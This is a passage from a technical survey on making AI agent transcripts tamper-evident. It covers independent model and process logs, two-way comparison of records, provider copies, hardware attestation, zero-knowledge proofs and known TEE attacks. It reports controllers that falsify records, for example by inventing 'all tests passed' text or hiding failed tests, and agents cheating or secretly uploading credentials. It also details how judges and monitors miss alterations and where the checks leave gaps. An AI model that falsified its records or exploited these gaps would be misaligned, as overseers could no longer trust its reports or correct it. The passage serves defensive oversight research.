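| 3 | The same, with its latest digest anchored | 0 |
| 4 | A log kept by several parties | 0 |

A framework whose controller computes its own hash chain would still be at level 1. A low level isn't necessarily bad engineering. A file that lets users resume an interrupted session can still work if the controller rewrites it, although it is poor evidence.

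Four of the sixteen projects were almost dormant, and the audit left out Claude Code because its source code isn't public. People re-judged 33 of the audit's verdicts and agreed with 26, slightly below the 80% target set in advance. None of those 33 verdicts concerned tamper evidence, so that finding is based only on language models' judgments.

### False records with valid hash chains

Dai and colleagues used aider, an open-source coding agent, to test what happens when a controller falsifies its record during a run. In 14 runs, a modified controller left the model's first reply out of the record. In 14 others, it added a closing paragraph that the model never wrote, saying every test had passed. The controller's own hash chain still verified in all 28 runs.

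Claude Sonnet 5 then read the records and answered questions about the runs. It quoted the invented paragraph as the agent's own statement all 14 times. When the researchers asked it directly whether each record was faithful, it doubted all 14, apparently because the paragraph mentions a test run whose output isn't in the record. It was much worse at noticing the missing replies. It doubted 7 of the 14 records with missing replies, and it also doubted 5 of 13 honest records.

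Unmodified controllers also leave things out of their records. In 28 runs of another coding agent, SWE-agent, the model (GPT-5.5) requested 412 tool calls. The saved records lacked 37 of them (9%), spread across 19 runs. In 21 cases the model had asked for several calls at once, which SWE-agent refuses, and in 14 it had included an option that SWE-agent doesn't accept. The other two cases remain unexplained.

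SWE-agent passed these refusals to the model but kept neither the request nor the refusal in its record. The 35 refused calls never ran, so the record is mostly missing attempts rather than completed actions. Those attempts could still matter to an investigator checking whether an agent tried something forbidden. Of 365 unaltered records from five controllers, 33 had an omission or a mislabelled message that could mislead a reader, and 31 of those came from SWE-agent.

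### How well readers spot altered records

To test readers, the researchers ran five open-source controllers on 14 coding tasks, twice each, with Claude Sonnet 5 as the agent's model. From these 140 runs they made 115 altered records, each with one message removed, rewritten or invented. Three models and a panel of twenty people then judged altered and clean copies:

| Reader | Altered copies flagged | Clean copies flagged | Removed messages noticed | Rewritten messages noticed | Invented messages noticed |
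|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 49% | 5% | 39% | 39% | 66% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85% | 42% | 83% | 79% | 93% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 49% | 20% | 22% | 46% | 80% |
| People, majority of three | 37% | 10% | 35% | 25% | 46% |

Gemini 3.1 Pro flagged the most altered records, but it also flagged many unaltered ones. If 10 of 100 records were altered, it would flag eight or nine of them and about 38 of the 90 clean ones, so roughly four in five of its warnings would be false. At that rate of alteration, about half of Claude Sonnet 5's warnings would be false, and it would miss half of the altered records. DeepSeek V4 Pro flagged records with a removed message about as often as clean ones.

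*trajectory-judge* (Mohammadi, 2026) shows that a detection rate can mislead without the false-alarm rate beside it. Mohammadi planted faults in correct runs of a simulated support desk, and four kinds of fault left the agent's final reply unchanged. A model that saw only the user's request and the final reply flagged 34% to 76% of these faults, depending on the kind. It saw the same text in the fault-free runs, so it flagged those just as often and had detected nothing. When told to check each step, the same model flagged every fault of these kinds and none of 100 clean runs.

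Before testing the readers, Dai and colleagues refined their alterations until Claude Sonnet 5 could no longer reliably tell which of two copies had been altered. This may have lowered Sonnet 5's score. Stronger models have come out since, but by Zhao's lemma none of them could find an omission that leaves no trace in the record.

The three models understood what they read. Working from the clean records, Claude correctly named the software fault behind the task in 91% of runs, Gemini in 74% and DeepSeek in 81%. They were worse at judging the quality of their evidence. Each model had to cite passages and say whether they were independent support or only the agent's own account. Claude classed 87% of its citations as independent, Gemini 96% and DeepSeek 94%. A fixed rule based on who wrote each passage counted only 69% as independent for Claude, 41% for Gemini and 48% for DeepSeek.

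Even that rule is lenient, because it counts tool output that the controller itself saved. Only 16% to 22% of the citations pointed to material written outside the controller.

*Truthgate* (2026), a study of cheating by coding agents, illustrates the danger of relying on a record that the agent can reach. In one staged case, a judge that read the agent's own copy of its transcript noticed a secret upload of a password-like credential. In another, a rewritten transcript fooled the judge. When live agents had the same access, none of their commands named the transcript file, so the study shows a weakness in the judge but doesn't show that agents tend to tamper with their transcripts.

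### Two logs and a comparison in both directions

A controller must send requests to a model to do its work, and it can affect things only by starting programs or changing files. Dai and colleagues therefore put a log at each of these points. The model log holds every request and reply, including most tool outputs, because the controller sends them back to the model in its next request. The process log lists the programs that ran, the files that changed, and whether each program ended normally or with an error.

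A separate program writes both logs to storage that the controller can't alter. It links the entries in a hash chain and has a public timestamping service date the latest one. Another program copies the controller's record while the controller is writing it, so a later edit to the file will make it differ from the copy. This copy can't reveal a message that was false or missing from the start, so the researchers also compare the controller's record with the model log.

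The comparison treats each model message, tool request and tool output as one item, and it runs in both directions:

1. It looks for every item from the model log in the controller's record. If one is absent, the controller omitted it or somebody removed it.
2. It looks for every item from the controller's record in the model log. If one is absent, somebody invented or reworded it.

Suppose the model in the small pipeline asked the controller to run the 200-question test three times. The comparison might look like this:

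| Model log | Controller's record | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| First run: 143 correct | First run: 143 correct | Match |
| Second run: 131 correct | No entry | Missing from the record |
| Third run: 128 correct | Third run: 138 correct | Reworded |
| No entry | Model's message: "The score has been approved" | Invented |

The firm's controller could also have run the test without involving the model, in which case the model log would have no record of the run. The process log would list each extra run, but the automatic comparison doesn't look for unrecorded processes, because the controllers' records have no matching entries. To find out how often the firm ran the test, an auditor would have to count the runs in the process log, and that count would cover only machines with a process log installed.

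The comparison doesn't use a model. Each controller's file format needs a rule, 15 to 26 lines of code, for splitting the record into items. Most formats also need exemptions for text that the controller legitimately writes itself, such as an error message. These exemptions affect the false-alarm rate, so it matters whether the researchers chose them before or after seeing the records.

### How the comparison did

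In the 28 aider runs with false records, the comparison found all 14 missing replies and all 14 invented paragraphs. It reported nothing on 28 honest aider records. The researchers repeated the false runs with the controller able to reach the network only through the logging program, and got the same counts.

The comparison also detected 98 of the 115 altered copies that the readers had judged. This result can't fairly be measured against the readers' because the researchers had used those runs to write the rules, and the comparison could use the clean originals. Of the 17 misses, 15 were in SWE-agent's format, where this test ran only the search for missing items.

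Later tests were closer to an auditor's position, with one unfamiliar record at a time and no clean copy:

| Test | Altered records detected | Clean records wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out records from five controllers | 109 of 115 | 37 of 115 with the exemptions named beforehand, 1 of 115 with all exemptions |
| New runs of three controllers, with every rule fixed first | 64 of 66 | 0 of 84 |
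| New runs of the other two controllers, with the same rules | 52 of 56 | 0 of 56 |

The held-out records came from runs in which the agent used DeepSeek V4 Pro. The comparison detected 43 of 44 removed messages, all 28 rewritten ones and 38 of 43 invented ones. Three of the five invented messages it missed were copies of real text from the log.

Most of the 37 false alarms had one cause. Many runs end with a tool output that the controller saves but never sends back to the model, so the model log doesn't contain it. The researchers had exempted this case in one controller's format, and they extended the exemption to two more after reading the records. The extension is reasonable, but it makes 1 in 115 an unreliable estimate of the false-alarm rate on new records.

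They addressed this problem by committing all the rules and exemptions to a public repository before running three of the controllers with GPT-5.5. The comparison detected all 19 invented messages, 16 of 17 rewritten ones and 29 of 30 removed ones. It flagged no invented or reworded text in the 84 clean records. To check that the rules weren't too loose to flag anything, they also compared 199 clean records from this test and the previous one with the log of a different run. The comparison flagged all 199.

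The zero refers only to the search for invented and reworded text. The search for missing text flagged 15 of the 84 clean records, all from SWE-agent. These flags were correct, because SWE-agent had dropped the calls. The search missed four other records with dropped calls.

Adding the other two controllers, cline and opencode, brought the number of clean records tested under fixed rules to 140, still with no false flags for invented or reworded text. The scoring script chosen in advance couldn't read opencode's database export properly and found only three of its eight removed messages. The comparison found all eight after the researchers decoded the export. With the original script, the detection total would be 47 of 56.

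The researchers also asked a model that knew the rules to get false entries past the comparison. It found one gap, which they repaired.

### When the controller lies to the model too

The model log won't expose a false tool output if the controller both gives it to the model and writes it in its own record, because the log and the record will match. Dai and colleagues tested this with a controller that reported failed software tests as passed, both to the model and in its record.

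Eleven of the 14 runs had a failed test to misreport. The model log contained the false result each time, so comparing it with the controller's record would have revealed nothing. But a program that runs software tests normally returns an exit code to the operating system, a number that shows whether the tests passed, and the process log had recorded it. Checking the exit codes exposed the lie in all 11 runs and flagged none of 14 honest runs.

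In most of these runs the agent fixed the software despite the false results, but in two it didn't. Given only the controller's record of those two runs, Claude Sonnet 5 correctly reported both times that the software was still broken. When it also had the independent record, which included the false line in the model log, it wrongly reported both times that the software was fixed. Two runs are too few to say how often this would happen, but they show why an auditor shouldn't treat the model log as evidence of what a program did.

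More generally, giving models the independent record to read as well made little difference. In the main set of runs, it changed how often they named the fault by at most about two percentage points. Most of the benefit came from comparing the two records mechanically.

### Copies held by the model's provider

Everything so far assumes that the operator is honest, because the operator controls the independent record and could rewrite it. But for calls to a commercial model, the provider may have its own copy. Dai and colleagues retrieved the provider's copies of all 708 model calls in the 84 runs with GPT-5.5. Every copy matched the model log byte for byte, and the comparison produced the same findings with the copies as with the log.

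An operator who wanted to hide a call would then have to remove it from the provider's systems as well as from the log, but this can be easy. OpenAI stores a retrievable copy only of calls made with storage switched on, according to its *Get chat completion* reference page. MetaCPAN's *OpenAPI::Client::OpenAI::Path::chat completions completion id*, which documents a program for using the same service, lists a command for deleting these copies. The operator can therefore decide whether the evidence exists and how long it lasts. An auditor would want the provider to confirm that storage was on throughout the period and that nobody had deleted anything.

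Copies can also be missing when nobody is hiding anything. In the later runs of cline and opencode, the provider returned copies of 426 of 584 calls. All 426 matched the log, but the other 158 calls had no outside copy to check against.

Providers also see only part of what happens. *Who Owns This Agent?* (2026), which proposes a way to trace an agent to the account behind it, assumes that a provider keeps its log for a limited time and can't observe the agent's tools or outside actions. In the small pipeline, the provider's copies might show that the model asked for a test run, but not whether the scoring program ran.

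### Other ways to watch from outside

Several research systems that observe agents from outside show how much a controller's record can omit even when every entry is true. In an example from *AgentSpy* (2026), the agent's record shows one tool call, which ran a script successfully. The operating system's logs show that the script started another program, which opened a file and connected to the network. *Agent-Warden* (2026) explains that agent-tracing tools record only what the participating software reports, so they may miss the actions of generated scripts and of programs started by other programs.

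*AgentSight* (2025) and *AgentLoupe* (2026) monitor the same two points as Dai and colleagues, the traffic with the model and the activity on the machine, but from inside the operating system. According to *AgentLoupe*, its method needs no changes to the agent's code and no intermediary program. Dai and colleagues call *AgentSight* the nearest earlier system. They add a comparison with the controller's own record and measure how well it works on unfamiliar records.

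The benchmark in *Auditing Agent Harness Safety* (2026) also collects its evidence through channels the agents can't manipulate, and takes snapshots of their environment before and after each run. This protects the evidence from the agents under test, but a reader still has to trust whoever runs the benchmark.

The two-way comparison is slightly older. *Reasoning Provenance for Autonomous AI Agents* (Vispute and Kadam, 2026) describes a design from Oracle in which an agent reports its own steps while three other programs log its tool calls, shell commands and file changes. After each session, a script compares the agent's report with the logs in both directions and calculates a score between 0 and 1. In one example, the agent reported searching the Montreal region, but its request had named Ashburn.

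Vispute and Kadam say a preliminary deployment on a working agent informed their design, but they give no measured results for the comparison. Their work may be the closest thing to a deployed system so far. No independent group appears to have repeated Dai and colleagues' tests.

#### Actions that no log recorded

Logs kept outside the controller can also lose records through ordinary faults. *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded* (2026) uses capture-recapture, a method biologists use to estimate animal populations, to estimate how many actions are missing from every log.

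The simplest form of the method needs two logs that lose records independently. Suppose log A has 40 actions and log B has 30, with 20 actions in both. Log A has two-thirds of the actions in log B, so its 40 actions are probably about two-thirds of the total, which gives an estimate of 60. The two logs together contain 40 + 30 − 20 = 50 different actions, so about ten are missing from both.

In the paper's main test, the range estimated from the two activity logs alone contained the true number of actions in only 10 of 277 runs. Adding a record of the system's final state to the estimate raised that to 269. The researchers had planned 300 runs but set 23 aside because of problems with the data's integrity.

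The simple calculation works only if the gaps in one log are unrelated to the gaps in the other. Someone who deliberately kept an action out of both logs would break that assumption, so the estimate is better for measuring accidental losses than for catching a dishonest operator.

### What the independent record can't show

The evidence for the two-way comparison comes from narrow conditions. Dai and colleagues tested five controllers on 14 coding tasks of at most seven minutes each, and one operator ran everything. They tested false writing during a run on only one controller, and lying to the model on only one other. Agents that work for days, or hand work to other agents, might produce records that the rules can't split correctly.

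The added time and storage are unlikely to be an obstacle. Routing a model call through the logging program added about a millisecond. In the runs with GPT-5.5, the independent record needed at least 1.08 times the space of the records it checked. As stored, it took 2.78 times the space, because two of the controllers rewrite their whole file at every step and the copying program kept each version.

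The search for invented text doesn't cover the prompts that a controller writes. In the small pipeline, somebody could add to the controller's record an instruction that the user never gave, and the comparison wouldn't flag it.

The last tool output of a run is another gap, because the controller never sends it back to the model. One of the two alterations missed in the runs with GPT-5.5 changed such an output, a test result, from failed to passed. The process log can expose that change through the exit code. But if the last output were the score of 143 and somebody changed it to 153, the scoring program's exit code would be the same.

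A match between the two records also doesn't prove that their content is true, and neither does a valid receipt. The log can show that the model wrote "all tests pass" but not that the tests passed.

The second record is independent only if the controller has no other route to the model and cannot write to the logs. In the 84 runs with GPT-5.5, the researchers enforced both conditions, and no connection bypassed the logging program. But the operator sets up those barriers and could remove them, or falsify entries before having them timestamped. If the provider has no copies of the model calls, an outsider has to trust the operator for both records.

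## Can attested hardware or proofs of computation replace trust in the controller?

An operator who runs the agent, the logging program and the storage can falsify every record. A customer who distrusts the operator may therefore want evidence from a source the operator can't easily alter. With hardware attestation, recent server processors can sign a statement of which program they loaded. A zero-knowledge proof can show mathematically that a computation was correct, no matter who owned the machine.

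Hardware attestation already works on large models with modest overhead. It can show that a known controller ran, but not that the controller is free of mistakes, that its inputs were true, or that nothing happened outside it. Researchers have broken the protection on several processors, mostly using the kind of access operators have to their own servers.

### What the processor signs

Suppose the firm in the small pipeline wants to show customers that the published version of its controller ran the 200-question test. It runs the controller in a trusted execution environment (TEE), a protected part of a computer that the rest of the machine can't read or alter. Many papers call it an enclave. *Double Blind Evals* explains the process, which has four main steps:

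1. The processor creates a fresh key and encrypts everything the TEE holds in memory. Software outside the TEE, including the cloud company's, can read only scrambled data.
2. As each layer of software loads, from the start-up code to the controller, the system adds its digest to a running value called the measurement.
3. The processor signs a report that contains the measurement. The signing key comes from a secret that the manufacturer built into the chip, and the manufacturer publishes certificates for genuine chips.
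4. The customer checks the signature and compares the measurement with the one that the published software should give.

The measurement is a short hash chain. Suppose it uses the same toy hash as the logs, which is the remainder after dividing by 97, and that the digests are 23 for the start-up code, 16 for the operating system and 31 for the controller. Joining 23 and 16 gives 2316, which hashes to 85. Joining 85 and 31 gives 8531, which hashes to 92, the final measurement. If the operator edits the controller and its digest becomes 32, the measurement becomes 93, and the customer rejects the report.

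The report also has a small free field for data from inside the TEE. The controller can put the digest of the score there, which ties the score to the code that produced it. The customer can supply a random number, called a nonce, that must appear in the report, so the operator can't pass off an old report as new.

The customer still needs to know that 92 is the right value. If the build is reproducible, anyone can compute the measurement from the published source. *Double Blind Evals* points out that just one honest rebuilder can expose a substitution by publishing a mismatch.

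With attestation, the customer no longer has to assume that the operator didn't alter the controller, but does have to assume that the chip's secret is safe, that the manufacturer certifies only genuine chips, and that the published code does what people think it does. Outsiders can't rebuild the chip's lowest-level software, which is closed source. But every buyer of the chip gets the same version, so an operator can't tailor it to deceive one customer.

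Hash-chained logs, such as the one Bindschaedler and colleagues built, leave a gap once an attacker takes over the machine. A working trusted execution environment (TEE) addresses this gap because the attacker still can't change the program inside it.

### From source code to a signed build

A measurement identifies a program, but people judge programs by their source code. Arko and Asad (2026), in *Kettle*, describe a tool from their company, Confidential.ai, that links the two by compiling software inside a TEE:

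1. The person who wants the program names an exact version of the source code and supplies a nonce.
2. A server starts a new TEE, which fetches the source and the libraries it needs and checks their digests.
3. Kettle compiles the program and hashes the result.
4. Kettle writes build provenance in SLSA's format, with the digests of all the inputs and outputs.
5. Kettle puts the digest of that document in the hardware report's free field, along with the nonce, and the processor signs the report.

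The processor's signature therefore covers the provenance. Unlike TanStack's builds, a Kettle build has no signing token to steal, and it starts in a fresh TEE with nothing left over from earlier builds.

| Attack | Detected? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Someone alters Kettle or its operating system | Yes | The measurement changes |
| Someone swaps a library before the build | Yes | Its digest doesn't match the project's list |
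| Someone swaps the finished program | Yes | Its digest doesn't match the provenance |
| Someone forges the provenance | Yes | Its digest doesn't match the signed report |
| The source code contains a backdoor | No | Kettle faithfully compiles the backdoor |
| A library's publisher releases a malicious version | No | The provenance correctly names that version |
| Someone breaks the chip's security | No | The attacker may be able to sign false reports |

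These answers follow from the design and are not test results. Arko and Asad also exclude physical attacks on the server, leaks through computation timing, and a host that refuses to run the build or stops it halfway.

In Kettle's current version, the project's own build scripts run in the same TEE as Kettle, and a sandbox to separate them is only planned. A malicious script that took control of Kettle might therefore be able to falsify the provenance before the processor signs it.

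Arko and Asad give no figures for Kettle's overhead, but Hugenroth, Lins and colleagues (2025) measured an earlier system that already has such a sandbox. In *Attestable builds*, they found that their prototype took 42 seconds to start and made builds take about 14% longer, or up to 68% longer with stricter sandboxes. It compiled large projects such as the Linux kernel and the Clang compiler, and Clang needed no changes to its code or build scripts.

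Hugenroth and colleagues believe that attested builds would have prevented or greatly limited the XZ Utils attack. Some of the malicious material was in the release archive but not in the public repository, so a build directly from the repository would have left it out. However, the attacker was a trusted contributor and might have found a way to put everything in the repository, and an attested build would then have included it.

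A firm may also want to keep its controller's source code private. *Attestable Audit* (2026) describes a builder that runs in a TEE and certifies that source code with a given digest produced a program with a given measurement. The customer sees neither the source nor the program. If an auditor has reviewed the source with that digest, the customer can match the review to the program that later runs, but still has to trust the auditor's judgment of the code.

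### Evaluations inside a TEE

*Attestable Audits*, a 2025 paper from Cambridge, applies the same idea to test scores. The model's owner and the auditor each send encrypted files to a TEE, which runs the test and produces a report with digests of the model, the test code, the questions and the result. The report goes into a public transparency log. When users query the model later, a TEE can attach a report to each reply to show that the reply came from the tested model. This would help when a model changes but its name stays the same.

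The design also covers quantized models, whose rounded weights no longer match the original publisher's signature. A TEE does the rounding and certifies that the weights with the new digest came from those with the old one. The paper suggests that this step could include fine-tuning. That would suit the small pipeline, because an auditor can't check fine-tuning by repeating it but could check a report the TEE made during the run.

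The researchers tested Llama-3.1-8B on 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks. Their TEE had only CPU cores and limited memory, so they had to quantize the model. The quantized model answered 51.4% of general-knowledge questions correctly, compared with 58.9% for the full-precision model on an unprotected GPU.

The TEE produced 1.84 tokens (pieces of words) a second, and the GPU produced 202. At 300 tokens per answer, the firm's 200-question test would take about nine hours in the TEE and five minutes on the GPU. The TEE cost $5.80 per 100,000 tokens, about 48 times the GPU's $0.12. The paper's introduction gives 21.7 times, but that ratio matches its price for an ordinary processor without a TEE.

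GPUs with their own protected mode have since removed most of this cost:

| Hardware | Model | Reported cost of protection |
|---|---|---|
| One NVIDIA H100 | Mistral-7B and Qwen3-30B-A3B | 11.5% to 20.2% lower throughput |
| Four NVIDIA B200s | MiniMax-M2.7, 229 billion parameters | About 1.5% lower throughput |
| Eight NVIDIA B200s | MiniMax-M2.7 | About 3% lower throughput |
| Eight NVIDIA B200s, training | Two models of 41 and about 43 billion parameters | 10% to 13% |

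The H100 figures come from *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026). The others come from Asad and Grunseid's *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) and describe a carefully tuned system. With standard software settings, they found penalties of 30% to 40%. They work for the company that makes Kettle, and they didn't measure how long it takes to start the TEE or check its report. Even the worst of these figures is far below the overhead of the 2025 prototype.

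#### A commercial model and a secret test

*Double Blind Evals* reports a test of Google's commercial model Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite in a TEE with one H100. The questions came from a reserve set of the AILuminate safety benchmark that no model had processed before. The evaluation group AVERI kept the questions secret from Google, and Google kept the model's weights secret from AVERI. A second test used private questions from Singapore's AI safety institute. The paper cites NVIDIA's figure of less than 5% overhead but doesn't measure the overhead in its own tests.

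Each side also has to be sure that the other's hidden code won't leak its secrets. The proposed solution lets a party hide parts of its code only if those parts use approved operations that can't send data out. Google's software couldn't fully meet this rule because replacing its proprietary components would have taken too much work. AVERI knew this and accepted the arrangement.

The attestation itself had two other gaps. Outsiders couldn't reproduce the TEE's operating system exactly, because building it requires private signing keys. Google's own services also signed and verified the hardware report. The usual argument for TEEs is that a cloud company and a chip manufacturer are unlikely to conspire against a customer. Google was both the cloud company and the owner of the model under test, so AVERI had to trust it more than the basic design requires.

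### Proofs without trusted hardware

Zero-knowledge proofs rely on the fact that checking a calculation can be much easier than doing it, rather than on a chip's secret. Suppose a server claims that 143 × 271 = 38,753. A checker can pick a small number, such as 7, and compare remainders. When divided by 7, 143 leaves a remainder of 3 and 271 leaves 5. The product of those remainders, 15, leaves 1, and so does 38,753. A false answer of 38,763 would leave 4, so it would fail the check.

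Some false answers would pass this test, but the server can't predict which, because it has to answer before the checker picks the number. Running a model is mostly multiplication and addition, which proof systems check with similar but far more elaborate tests. The "zero-knowledge" part hides private values such as the weights, so a firm could prove, without revealing the model, that a model with a certain digest gave certain answers.

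The main obstacle to proofs of computation is that they are slow. *Attestable Audits* describes proofs of model inference as "orders of magnitude slower" than its own method, which was already slow. One of the systems that Basu cited is thousands of times slower than running the model. These figures are second-hand and proof systems are improving, so the gap may now be smaller. But even a tenfold improvement would leave that system hundreds of times slower than the model alone, while a TEE on a modern GPU adds between a few per cent and a few tens of per cent to the running time.

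The same technique can apply to builds. *Verifiable Provenance of Software Artifacts with Zero-Knowledge Compilation* (2026) considers proofs that a particular compiler turned particular source code into a particular program. Like an attested build, such a proof would spare users from repeating the build, but it wouldn't require them to trust a chip manufacturer. The paper notes that stronger assurance usually takes more computation.

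### What a known controller can still get wrong

If the published controller marks blank answers as correct, every run will have the same measurement, 92, and wrong scores. Outsiders may find the mistake by reading the published source, but the hardware report only confirms that the faulty program ran. A zero-knowledge proof would likewise show only that the program followed its faulty instructions.

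A controller can also change after it starts. *Double Blind Evals* warns that if a TEE allows remote logins, an administrator could alter the code after the processor has signed the report, so the TEE's software has to block such access. The paper also speculates that if a model tried to alter its own controller, the measurement would no longer match and the TEE would halt at once. But the measurements it describes are taken as the software loads, so a later change would go unnoticed unless something measured the software again. If an agent can run any command on its own machine, the controller needs protection from the agent as well as from the operator.

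Attested hardware, like receipts, does not detect false inputs. The processor will sign a report even if it covers a wrong search result or a dataset with wrong answers.

The report also covers only what happens inside the TEE. The firm could first run the test privately on an ordinary computer, or get three genuine reports from the attested controller and publish only the one for 143. The machine's owner can switch off a TEE during a run that is going badly. One valid report or proof therefore leaves the claim "we ran the test only once" undecidable in Zhao's sense.

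The arrangement with Google handles this better because nothing runs until both parties approve it and the evaluator holds the secret questions, not because of the processor. The evaluator therefore has an independent record of how many times the model has answered those questions. In the small pipeline, the 200 questions are public, so nobody outside the firm can keep that count.

### When the chip's secret isn't safe

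Someone who extracts a chip's signing key can sign reports for code that never ran. The measurement would be the expected 92 and the nonce would be fresh, so the customer's verifier would accept the report. Several findings since late 2025 have had this effect or a similar one:

| Finding | Access the attacker needs | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| TEE.fail, October 2025 | Physical access to the server | The attacker can extract attestation keys from Intel and AMD systems |
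| Attack on AMD's EPYC Milan, May 2026 | Software only | The attacker can extract the root secret behind the chip's attestation keys |
| DDRop, September 2026 | Control of the server's software and brief physical access | On Intel systems, the attacker's software can pass as trusted software |
| Mior, November 2026 | Control of the start-up firmware and of the hypervisor, which manages virtual machines | On AMD systems, reports for malicious software can describe harmless software |
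| Skyfall, November 2026 | Control of the hypervisor | On AMD systems, the attacker can read secrets inside the TEE |

According to SecurityWeek, keys taken with TEE.fail also let attackers defeat NVIDIA's GPU protection and run AI workloads outside any TEE. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) presents the attack on EPYC Milan. Verifiers can normally refuse reports from chips with outdated firmware, but that may not help if an attacker has the root secret used to derive the signing keys.

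Manufacturers don't promise to stop physical attacks. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) repeats the company's position that such attacks are out of scope. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) gives the same reason for planning no mitigation. The DDRop attack, described in The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026), also requires physical access, but only briefly.

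Mior and Skyfall are different because AMD's design is supposed to withstand a malicious host. The Hacker News' *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (2026) reports that AMD dated its first fixes for both 12 August. AMD planned to send server makers further updates in November for Skyfall and in December for Mior. Customers get these updates from the server makers, so some machines will probably remain exposed longer. The researchers ran Mior on only one processor but consider two earlier generations potentially affected.

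Attestation can also fail without a stolen key. SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) describes research led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden, which found that a user's software could verify a genuine TEE and then send its data to a different, compromised machine. The researchers tested seven ways of tying the attestation report to the connection, and none prevented this. The flaw affected Meta's private processing system for WhatsApp, among others.

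These findings matter most when the operator is the suspect. A firm that owns its server can open the case, replace the start-up firmware and control the hypervisor, so it has every kind of access listed in the table. A report therefore deserves more weight if the machine is in a data centre owned by someone else who has no stake in the result. Hosting the TEE elsewhere doesn't help against a government that can compel the host to cooperate. In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) rated twenty ways to monitor, verify or control deployed AI models and found none adequate against a highly capable state that runs the model itself.

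*Attestable Audits* suggests running the same test on several manufacturers' hardware, so that each reader can choose which report to trust. A forger would then have to break every system the reader relies on. But every extra TEE receives the secret questions and the model's weights, so an attacker could steal both by breaking any one TEE.
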